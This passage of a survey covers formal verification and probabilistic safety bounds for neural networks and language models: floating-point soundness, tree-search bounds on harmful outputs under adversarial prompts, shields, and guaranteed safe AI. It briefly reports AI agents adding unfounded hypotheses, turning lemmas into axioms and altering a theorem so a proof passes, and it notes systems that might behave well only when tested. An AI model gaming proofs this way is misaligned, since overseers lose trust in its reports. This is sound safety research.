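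Besides triggering a backdoor, rounding can change the entire function a network computes. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that for any function of inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network outputs exactly the function's rounded value at every floating-point input in that range. This holds even for networks without activation functions, which over the real numbers can compute only w·x + b. A verifier could therefore correctly find that the real-number version of such a network is linear while the running program computes something completely different.

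The theorem also shows that interval propagation through the constructed network, using the same rounding, gives the exact smallest and largest output on every box. So if a robust classifier exists, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust by interval propagation. The low certified accuracies of current networks therefore do not reflect a limit on what floating-point networks can represent. However, the theorem assumes a fixed order of additions and correctly rounded activation functions, and it does not show that training would find such a network.

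Designs that work over the reals may also need changing. Hwang and colleagues discuss the formula

½ (ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)),

which in exact arithmetic gives the smaller of x and y. With 32-bit numbers, x = 1 and y = 10⁻⁸, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the result is 0.

### TorchLean's number models

The kinds of arithmetic in which TorchLean can evaluate a graph differ in how much has to be assumed about them.

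| Arithmetic | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Theorems about gradients and bounds | Defined in Lean |
| Real numbers rounded after each operation | Theorems about accumulated error | Defined in Lean |
| 32-bit numbers, bit by bit | Running programs with a precise meaning | Defined in Lean |
| Lean's built-in floats | Fast execution | Assumed to behave correctly |
| GPU code | Faster execution | Assumed or tested |

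George and colleagues prove that the second and third models agree for the core operations, provided that no result overflows or is otherwise non-finite. A bound on accumulated rounding error therefore also applies to the bit-level program on such runs. They also prove that intervals with bit-level endpoints contain the exact results of individual operations.

They do not prove that any actual chip matches the bit-level model. Lean treats a GPU kernel as an external function with a contract that covers details such as input shapes, rounding and the order of additions. Developers can test whether the kernel meets this contract, but they have not proved that it does.

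Lean's proof checker has no definition it can use to calculate the values of Lean's built-in floats. This matters because TorchLean's certificate theorems apply only if the check returns true. When a compiled checker using built-in floats prints "true", it reports the result of a run, but the proof checker has not derived the theorem's premise. The user therefore has to trust the compiler and the processor as well.

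Such a replay may also round the wrong way. If the exact upper bound is 1 + 10⁻¹⁷, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the checker accepts it as "at most 1". TorchLean relied on this kind of replay for the six digit-classifier properties it verified in its competition-style test. These results are good evidence, but weaker than a proof that the proof checker has accepted.

Bit-level arithmetic removes the ambiguity but is very slow. George and colleagues tried it on a neural controller, paired with a second network meant to prove that the controlled system settles down. The second stage of training searches for states that violate the stability conditions and adjusts the networks to remove the violations. With the same starting weights and settings, this stage took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. PyTorch's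 highly optimised code probably accounts for some of the difference. It would usually make more sense to train with fast arithmetic and use the exact semantics only to check the finished network.

### Verifying the code

A verified GPU kernel would come with a proof that its output matches the specified operation for a stated rounding and order of additions. That proof would replace part of the contract, so results about the bit-level model could apply to the fast code. George and colleagues name verified kernels for important operations as a possible future step.

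Another approach is to write the network as C code and give it to general-purpose software verifiers, which model floating-point numbers directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 examples with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the examples and an incorrect one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

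Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating point by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. The computation then reduces to integer arithmetic, where sums do not depend on order unless they overflow. This could let the verifier and the running network agree exactly.

### Conservative error margins

A tempting shortcut is to verify a network for ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, since the rounding error may be larger than the allowance. Murray calculates how large it can be and subtracts it. The new test for an image is

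margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where the margin is the one that the running network computes. E₁ limits the effect of rounding at the image itself, and the argument needs it to get from the computed margin to the exact one. Lε covers the move to any other image in the region, in exact arithmetic. E₂ covers the return to the running network's margin there. With a margin of 2, Lε = 1.6 and two errors of 0.05, the image passes with 0.3 to spare. With a margin of 1.65 it would pass the old test and fail the new one.

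The error terms build on a standard bound. Apart from a tiny allowance for numbers near zero, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. This holds for every order of addition, although Murray's Rocq proof fixes one order. For the unit with 512 ones, the bound is just over 1,000. A verifier that allowed for this error would have to consider the output 0, and so could not miss the backdoor in the way that interval arithmetic did.

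Murray's certifier rejected every known counterexample and certified nothing on the altered networks. The table shows how much the margins reduce certification on normally trained networks. For the last column, a 64-bit run of the same network helps tighten the error terms before deployment.

| Test set | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified with error margins | With a 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
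| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is largest for CIFAR-10 because its images have 3,072 input values, and vectors that long make the rounding terms large compared with the small ε. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.2 percentage points.

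The method stops working at 16-bit precision, and many deployed networks use 16 bits or fewer. With 784 products, the factor in the rounding bound is about 0.005% for 32-bit numbers but 47% for 16-bit numbers, and the certifier could not certify any 16-bit example. GPUs often add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which would allow a better bound, but Murray leaves that to future work.

### What a user still has to trust

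Even with these margins, the trusted base of a deployed network is large. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, apart from some standard facts about matrices taken as axioms, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory covers ReLU and other activation functions that involve no rounding, but not combined operations or hardware-specific kernels. It also assumes standard rounding, so Murray had to run the networks outside TensorFlow, which replaces very small numbers with zero.

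The user also has to trust that the program loads the verified weights, that input preparation matches the specification, and that the compiler, the GPU's software and the chip work correctly. *TAO* addresses part of this by checking the results of actual runs. It accepts a result if each operation is within a tolerance based on theoretical rounding bounds and measured errors. This check can catch a faulty or dishonest computation, but the measured tolerances are not proved limits, and the check would also accept a wrong answer if the model's operations were computed correctly.

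## Probability bounds on what language models write

A language model's replies are random even if its network computes exactly what it should. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces a stop marker. To assess how safe a model is on a given prompt, we fix the sampling settings and choose a judge, a program that accepts or rejects any finished reply. The aim is to bound the failure probability p, the total probability of the replies that the judge rejects.

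The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. One forward pass, a single run of the network, gives the probability of every possible next token. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10¹⁵⁰ replies of 32 tokens, so nobody can compute p by going through them all.

### What sampling can establish

The simplest approach is to generate n independent replies and count the failures. If there are none, then with 95% confidence p is at most the solution of

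(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 10,000 replies this gives a bound of about 0.0003. A billion queries with the same prompt could still produce about 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about 3 million replies without a failure.

Failures this rare seem to occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Some of that increase could come from errors by the language model that judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if every reply were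 harmless.

### BEAVER

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, search the tree of possible replies instead of sampling from it. The search starts with the empty reply, which has probability 1 and is unresolved. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the most probable unresolved reply.
2. If it is only partial, run the network once and divide its probability among its continuations.
3. If it is finished, run the judge and add its probability to either the accepted total or the rejected total.

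The search ends when no unresolved reply has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes. At every point

rejected total ≤ p ≤ 1 − accepted total,

because dividing a reply's probability among its continuations neither creates nor destroys any. These bounds are deterministic, with no confidence level attached.

In Wadhwa and colleagues' toy example, a model responds to a request to list files by writing a shell command, and the judge rejects any command that contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. The model starts with `ls` (probability 0.60), `echo` (0.15), `rm` (0.12), `chmod` (0.05) or `cat` (0.05), or it returns nothing (0.03). Later tokens can't remove a forbidden word, so the search can immediately reject commands that start with `rm` or `chmod`.

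| Forward pass | What it resolves | Accepted | Rejected | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty reply | `rm` and `chmod` | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 1 |
| 2. `ls` | Nothing yet | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 1 |
| 3. `ls -la` | `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18) | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
| 4. `echo` | Nothing yet | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
| 5. `echo ~` | `echo ~` (0.10) | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.42 |

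With a tolerance of 0.08, the search stops here because the most probable unresolved replies each have probability 0.06. The unresolved replies have a total probability of 0.25, which is the gap between the bounds.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial reply per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. Any such method has to expand every partial reply whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. But the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved reply, not their total, so with a tolerance of 0.001, 250 unresolved replies could still leave a gap of 0.25 between the bounds.

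Real vocabularies are too large to keep every continuation. BEAVER keeps at most 500 tokens at each step, covering up to 99% of the probability, and counts the rest as unresolved. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) had already applied model checking to text generation in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, but only to a version restricted to the few most likely tokens at each step. A result about the restricted version bounds the full model only if one also accounts for the missing tokens.

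The experiments used five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a failure. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B:

| What the judge rejects | Maximum length | Passes per prompt | Average gap | p above 10% | p at most 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses from a leaked collection | 16 tokens | 16 | 0.004 | 153 | 147 | 0 |
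| Code that matches a rule for insecure C or C++ | 32 tokens | 1,131 | 0.25 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Text with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more | 32 tokens | 560 | 0.22 | 54 | 142 | 104 |

A prompt on either of the longer tasks took about two minutes, with 32 prompts running at once. All 300 prompts for a task took under 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. Tighter bounds required much more computation. On the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but raised the number of passes from about 220 to 6,100.

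BEAVER is good at proving that a model fails often but much less useful for proving that failures are rare. For Llama-3.3-70B, the lower bound on the probability of toxic text averaged 76%. On the two longer tasks, the tokens and partial replies BEAVER dropped had an average total probability of about 2%, and the upper bound on p cannot fall below that total. By comparison, 10,000 samples without a failure give an upper bound of 0.03%, though only with 95% confidence.

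Ordinary statistical sampling also compares well with BEAVER at the 10% threshold. If 29 random replies contain no failure, p is below 10% with 95% confidence, and 29 replies of 32 tokens take at most 928 passes. Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER proved p above 10% for up to 7.6 times as many prompts as sampling did. However, the sampling method in that comparison only adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies it draws, which gives deterministic bounds but makes poor use of the samples. BEAVER's advantage over ordinary sampling is that its bounds are certain, rather than that it takes less computation.

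### Searching for rare failures

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but only for failures. They average the network's internal activations over 64 harmful replies and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction that tends to indicate harm. The search favours probable partial replies whose activations point in this direction. When the judge rejects a partial reply, the method stops extending it and adds its probability to a lower bound on p.

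The lower bound is deterministic, assuming a rejected partial reply stays rejected whatever follows. If the direction predicts harm poorly, the bound will be loose but still valid. The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling, so it is only statistical.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the judge counted any reply that contained one of three chemical names as a failure. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no failures and gave an upper bound of 0.052 on the probability of failure. The search proved a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. On average, a billion such queries would therefore produce at least about 400 failures, and possibly as many as 52 million. For Phi-4, on a similar prompt, the lower bound was only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

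The second phase of the printed pseudocode extends promising replies to full length but never removes a reply after counting it as a failure. Implemented as printed, it could count the same reply repeatedly and report a "lower bound" above p. The omission is easy to fix and does not affect the mathematical argument, but a user of the bound has to trust that the actual code includes the fix.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on two models, two tasks and 50 prompts each, with the same budget for each prompt. Their version proved that p was above 10% in 51 of the 200 cases, and BEAVER did so in 92. This threshold favours BEAVER, which starts with the most probable replies, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for failures too rare to appear in a sample.

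### Estimates without a guarantee

Other methods estimate very small probabilities without proving that the estimate is close. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, draw k replies x₁, …, x_k from the altered model, and correct for the change:

estimate of p = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a rejected reply and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the reply's probabilities under the original and altered models. Suppose 10% of the altered model's replies are rejected, and each rejected reply is 1,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size with 500 samples.

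As with likelihood weighting, the estimate converges to p but can be far too low after a limited number of samples. This can happen here if the altered model rarely writes the kind of failure the original is prone to. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and found that they mostly matched, but a check of that size cannot confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹².

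*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes multilevel splitting, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of all cases reach the first level of severity, and a tenth of the cases at each level reach the next, the probability of reaching the sixth level is one in a million. At each level, the algorithm discards the milder cases, copies the others and varies the copies at random.

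Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a similar procedure to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs only the models' replies, so it works on models with secret weights. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, made by turning random vectors into tokens, so Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

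*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs tend to cause errors and samples more of them. At error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, its standard errors are about 1% of the estimate. At 0.01%, plain sampling would need about 100 million samples to match this. The standard error is itself estimated from the sample, so it may not reflect a group of errors on inputs that the method rarely samples.

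### Proofs about the code around the model

If a program can judge a reply, an operator can run it on every reply and withhold the ones it rejects. No rejected reply then reaches the user, whatever p is. (This doesn't protect against someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes the filter, which is why Wadhwa and colleagues want bounds on the model itself.)

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) extends this approach. It leaves the language model unverified and has Lean check certificates about the ordinary computations that use the model's output.

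| Part of the system | What Lean proves | What stays outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an answer | An answer goes out only if enough of its claims have support and few enough face contradiction. | Another model splits the answer into claims and judges the evidence correctly. |
| Searching documents | For a fixed list of rewordings, a document's similarity score changes by at most a computed amount. | The rewordings really have the same meaning. |
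| Acting through tools | Every action meets its stated conditions, and each step starts from the state that the last one left. | The conditions rule out everything harmful. |

Suppose a medical answer contains five claims with weights 3, 2, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and a retrieved document contradicts the fourth. Contradicted claims then make up 1.5/8, or about 19%, of the total weight. If the limit is 10%, the system must withhold the answer, even if the other claims are strongly supported. The theorem behind this rule is easy to prove because the certificate defines "released" as meeting the two thresholds. Recognising the contradiction is harder, and the system relies on the unverified model to do it. On a question-answering benchmark with artificially inserted contradictions, the system caught all of them and had a false-block rate of 6.4%.

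Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe proposed actions into an agent's work on a set of files. The Lean-checked rules blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Of the six that the Lean-checked rules allowed, five were deletions within the permitted number, and the sixth moved a recent file, which was allowed because the rule for moves had no condition on a file's age. The proof was correct in every case, since each permitted action met the stated conditions. The rules blocked none of six legitimate deletions and similar actions, but a sample this small is consistent with a false-block rate as high as 39%.

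Parts of the design are unfinished. The Lean proof of a theorem about how small disturbances grow through a pipeline covers only two stages. The record meant to accompany each reply and summarise its certificates exists as a specification but not as compiled Lean code.

### Other prompts, other judges

A bound for one prompt can be far off for a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one rewording of the request.

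To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a distribution and run BEAVER on each. Their email distribution consists of 10,000 combinations of 50 requests with adversarial instructions. From a sample of 300 prompts, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution make each of the five models reveal an address with probability above 10%. The bound for each prompt is deterministic, and only the generalization from the sample to the whole distribution is statistical. The result does not extend to the prompts that ordinary users type.

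The results depend just as much on the judge. One of Nazeri and colleagues' judges rejects any reply that names one of three hacking tools, so it would reject a refusal that mentioned one of them and accept instructions that used a different tool. With a learned judge, the results also depend on the threshold. In an earlier experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B, raising the toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts with p above 10% from 243 of 318 to 201.

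The assumption that a reply with a rejected beginning stays rejected, however it continues, also limits which properties can be used. It holds for "contains a forbidden word" but not for "gives a wrong final answer", because after a wrong answer the model might still write the right one later. BEAVER needs the assumption only when it judges partial replies as a shortcut, but Nazeri and colleagues' lower bound depends on it.

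### Long replies and tools

The number of plausible replies grows exponentially with length. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens and writes at least ten tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop after 1,023 forward passes, because every partial reply of ten tokens has a probability just under 0.001. It would not have finished any replies, so the bounds would still be 0 and 1 unless the judge could already reject some of the partial replies.

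The experiments with BEAVER cut replies off at 16 or 32 tokens and treated them as finished, so anything harmful after that point did not count. Nazeri and colleagues allow 128 tokens, but they only need to find some of the failures.

Models that reason before they answer are even harder to bound, because their reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and bound only the answer that follows. For one model, the draft code in the reasoning passed the security check in 164 samples, but in 80 of those the answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure. In the cases they inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the risky line.

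Tools and conversations add randomness from outside the model, because the next token may depend on a web page or on what the user types. The network supplies no probabilities for these. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user, but the estimate then also depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### Sampling settings

Most deployed models adjust the raw probabilities before sampling. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and other settings exclude unlikely tokens. BEAVER's main results are for temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. With a temperature of 0.7 and at most 20 candidate tokens, the number of undecided prompts for Qwen3-4B on the code task fell from 144 to 9, and nearly all the newly decided prompts had p at most 10%.

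Lowering the temperature can make a model more likely to give an unacceptable reply. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives an unacceptable one-token reply with probability 0.4 and each of two acceptable ones with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the unacceptable reply every time. A bound therefore has to be computed for the decoding settings in use, which anyone running an open-weight model can change.

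Two runs of BEAVER with identical settings differed on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in a task, because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. The bounds are deterministic only for the probabilities that the search received, which may differ slightly from those returned for a user's next query.

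## What the proofs assume about specifications and the world

A bound on a network's output does not cover what the output causes, such as whether a car stops in time or a patient takes the wrong dose. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees that would. Their approach has three parts:

- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
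- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or bounds the probability that it does not.

They start from the very strict safety standards that aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous, and that testing alone cannot show that they meet such standards. Testers may miss an input that causes a failure, an opponent may find it later, and a system might behave well only when it detects a test. The guarantee therefore has to come from a model. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally, because the verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect.

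They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. But loads and steel are much easier to describe mathematically than people, so the comparison is most convincing for AI systems that operate in similarly simple environments.

### Specifying what is acceptable

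No formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Proofs about image classifiers therefore use a substitute, usually local robustness, which requires the classifier to give the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε. A photograph taken a moment later can fall outside this guarantee, because one step by the pedestrian can change many pixels by far more than ε.

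The substitute can also include too much. Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian who is brighter than the dark road by only 2% of the full brightness range. Suppose also that a verifier proves that the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most 3% of that range. One of those images shows the same road without the pedestrian, so the proof guarantees that the network is wrong about at least one of the two images.

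Dalrymple and colleagues reply that it can be easier to write a specification for the whole system than for its parts. For example, a rule that the car must not hit anything does not require a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels. The hard part is then the world model, which has to limit how far the car's estimate of its surroundings can be from the truth. The proof about the car in a crosswind assumed such a limit, but nobody had proved that a real sensor would stay within it.

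Some properties are hard to define even for the whole system. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm, for example, depends on facts about the reader. A dose safe for most adults may be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. "Harm" is also vague, so people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

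A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system optimises for the substitute. A chatbot could reduce complaints by giving advice whose harm takes years to appear. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When a specification is learned from people's choices, even unlimited data may fit several explanations. Someone who always takes the same road to work may prefer it because it is fast or because it is pretty. If the road closes, the best alternative depends on which reason is correct.

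Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should optimise. That is fair, but a rough statement is a bigger problem for a proof, which covers only what is in its specification, than for an approach that offers weaker guarantees. They also expect AI to help with specification, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. This seems useful, since people often find it easier to judge a case than to write a definition.

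Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not merely practical, partly on the grounds that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. But verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and tools still solve most of the competition's instances, so this result alone does not rule out useful specifications.

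### When the data change

Bounds computed from a sample don't require a description of the world, but they assume that new data come from the same distribution. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of photographs taken by day and 20% of those taken at night. A test set of 10,000 photographs includes 500 taken at night, so the overall error rate is 1.95%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. In winter, half the photographs are taken at night, and the true error rate rises to 10.5%. This exceeds the bound, which is valid only for the mix of photographs that the test set was drawn from.

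One remedy is to bound the error separately for day and night. The same test data give upper bounds of about 2.4% by day and 26% at night, with 95% confidence that both hold. The error rate is then at most 26% for any mix of the two. This bound holds in winter too, but it is much looser and still does not cover fog if the test set contained none.

People can also change the distribution by reacting to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (With 95% confidence, the upper bound is about three per million.) They add that this conclusion may not hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

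Suppose the car fails once in every 1,000 times that someone cuts in closely, and never otherwise. During the test, someone cuts in closely once every 10,000 miles, so the car fails about once in ten million miles and will probably pass. Other drivers then learn that the car always gives way and start to cut in closely every 100 miles. The failure rate rises to ten per million miles, more than three times the 95% bound, although the car has not changed. A new test would give a valid bound for the new traffic until drivers adapted again.

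### Modelling the world

A world model could include such reactions, if someone can build it. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives reasons to doubt that this is possible for the real world. It argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules a prover would need accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Engineers have known about these practical limits for decades.

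Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies, for any given synthetic DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker objects that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what all human DNA does, and the calculation would also need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

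Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to doubts about world models. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest deploying some systems for limited periods and verifying them again before each renewal. The formula is sound, but ε is a judgement about the world that no proof checker can confirm.

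Another reply is that the model can allow a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier then has to prove safety for all of them. The crosswind proof treats the wind this way. This approach makes the system more cautious. For example, if any pedestrian in the model can step into the road at any moment, a car may have to pass every pavement at walking pace.

They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every action that the verifier might approve. Also, even if an AI can predict the world, people may not be able to inspect the model it uses.

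Their most general reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge those assumptions, which is an advantage over a test report that leaves them unstated, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

These objections are much weaker against narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Comparing a sequence with a fixed list of pathogens does not require a theory of disease, although the list will not include a pathogen nobody has thought of.

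*Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, by an advocate of the approach, describes how researchers automatically converted a trained network's algorithm into Python code. They then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Its specification is easy because mathematics already defines addition. The critic in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of generally capable AI.

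### A shield that learns

A shield is a program that checks each action proposed by an untrusted controller and replaces any action it cannot approve. If its world model is very cautious, the shield will block many harmless actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the shield improve its model while the system runs, so that it blocks fewer of them.

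One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e. The controller can choose a new action at least every T seconds. If the train is at position x with speed v, can accelerate at rate A and can brake at rate B, the shield allows acceleration only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for T seconds, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. A train that obeys this rule can always brake in time, so it stays safe for any number of steps, however the controller was trained.

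In a more realistic version, a command to accelerate at rate u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield uses the worst values within given bounds on both. The table shows the effect for a train at 20 metres per second, with T = 1 second and a command to accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². The bounds are made up for illustration.

| What the shield knows | θ | φ | Guaranteed braking | Distance needed to allow acceleration |
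|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact response | 1 | 0 | 1 m/s² | 241 m |
| Loose bounds at the start | 0.8 to 1.2 | At most 0.3 | 0.5 m/s² | 483 m |
| Tighter bounds after measurements | 0.95 to 1.05 | At most 0.05 | 0.9 m/s² | 268 m |

People prove in advance that the rule is safe for all values within the bounds, using a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. While the train runs, the shield only has to update the bounds and evaluate the formula.

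The updates come from noisy measurements, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. Suppose a sensor's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1 m/s². For a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, a bound from one reading needs a margin of 0.56 m/s², and a bound from the average of 100 independent readings needs only 0.056 m/s². The shield subtracts each update's failure probability from a total budget. A budget of 10⁻⁶, for example, allows 100 updates at 10⁻⁸ each. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating the bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of the train ever becoming unsafe is at most the original budget.

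The guarantee would fail if the controller could take many readings and keep only the most favourable. It is the same mistake as picking the classifier with the best test score out of 1,000 and using that score to estimate its accuracy. The part of the system that selects and weights the readings therefore must not have access to their values, and no reading may count in more than one control cycle.

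The theorem also assumes what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment. The real train must follow the stated equation for some fixed θ and φ, and the sensor's errors must have the stated distribution. The shield cannot detect that the equation is wrong, because it only learns the values in it. If rain halves the braking after the measurements, θ has changed and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't apply if the sensor has a constant error, however many readings the shield averages.

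A monitor could compare predicted and actual braking. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitors, with a backup controller for systems such as cars that cannot simply switch off. This helps if the monitor reacts while the car still has room to stop.

### Proofs written by AI

Of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI, the verifier has gained most from recent progress. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues called the labour of formal proof a very high burden and proposed training AI to do much of it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. In October, Anthropic reported proofs for 123 software libraries. Coretto estimates, without measurements, that AI tools cut the time spent on new problems in statistical theory nearly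 tenfold.

People still have to choose the definitions and check that the formal statement means what they intended. Coretto at first misstated a result about the LASSO, a regression method that can handle more variables than observations. An early version of the formalisation stated that, for a given number of variables p, there is a constant c such that a certain condition fails with probability at most c/p. This is true of any condition, because setting c equal to p makes the bound 1. Lean accepted the statement and would also have accepted a proof of it. In the corrected version, the same constants appear in the hypotheses and the conclusion, so nobody can choose them afterwards to make the bound trivial.

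AI agents make similar mistakes when a proof is difficult. In one project that Coretto describes, agents added four hypotheses with no basis in the textbook to candidate versions of a theorem. In another, an agent turned difficult lemmas into axioms, and a model changed a hypothesis so that the code proved something other than the paper's claim. The proof checker accepted all of these. An added axiom would appear in Lean's list of axioms, but finding an added hypothesis requires comparing the theorem with its source.

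Formalisation can also reveal a gap that human readers miss. The usual proof that maximum likelihood estimates are approximately normal applies the law of large numbers at a point that depends on the sample, but the law covers only fixed points. For example, let fₙ(θ) be 1 if θ = 1/n and 0 otherwise. At every fixed θ, fₙ(θ) converges to 0, but fₙ(1/n) is always 1. The textbook theorem is still true, because its other conditions can justify the step. Coretto's five formalisations needed 32 mathematical conditions, of which the sources state 22 and leave nine implicit. The remaining one, the rule about fixed points, had no identifiable basis in the sources.

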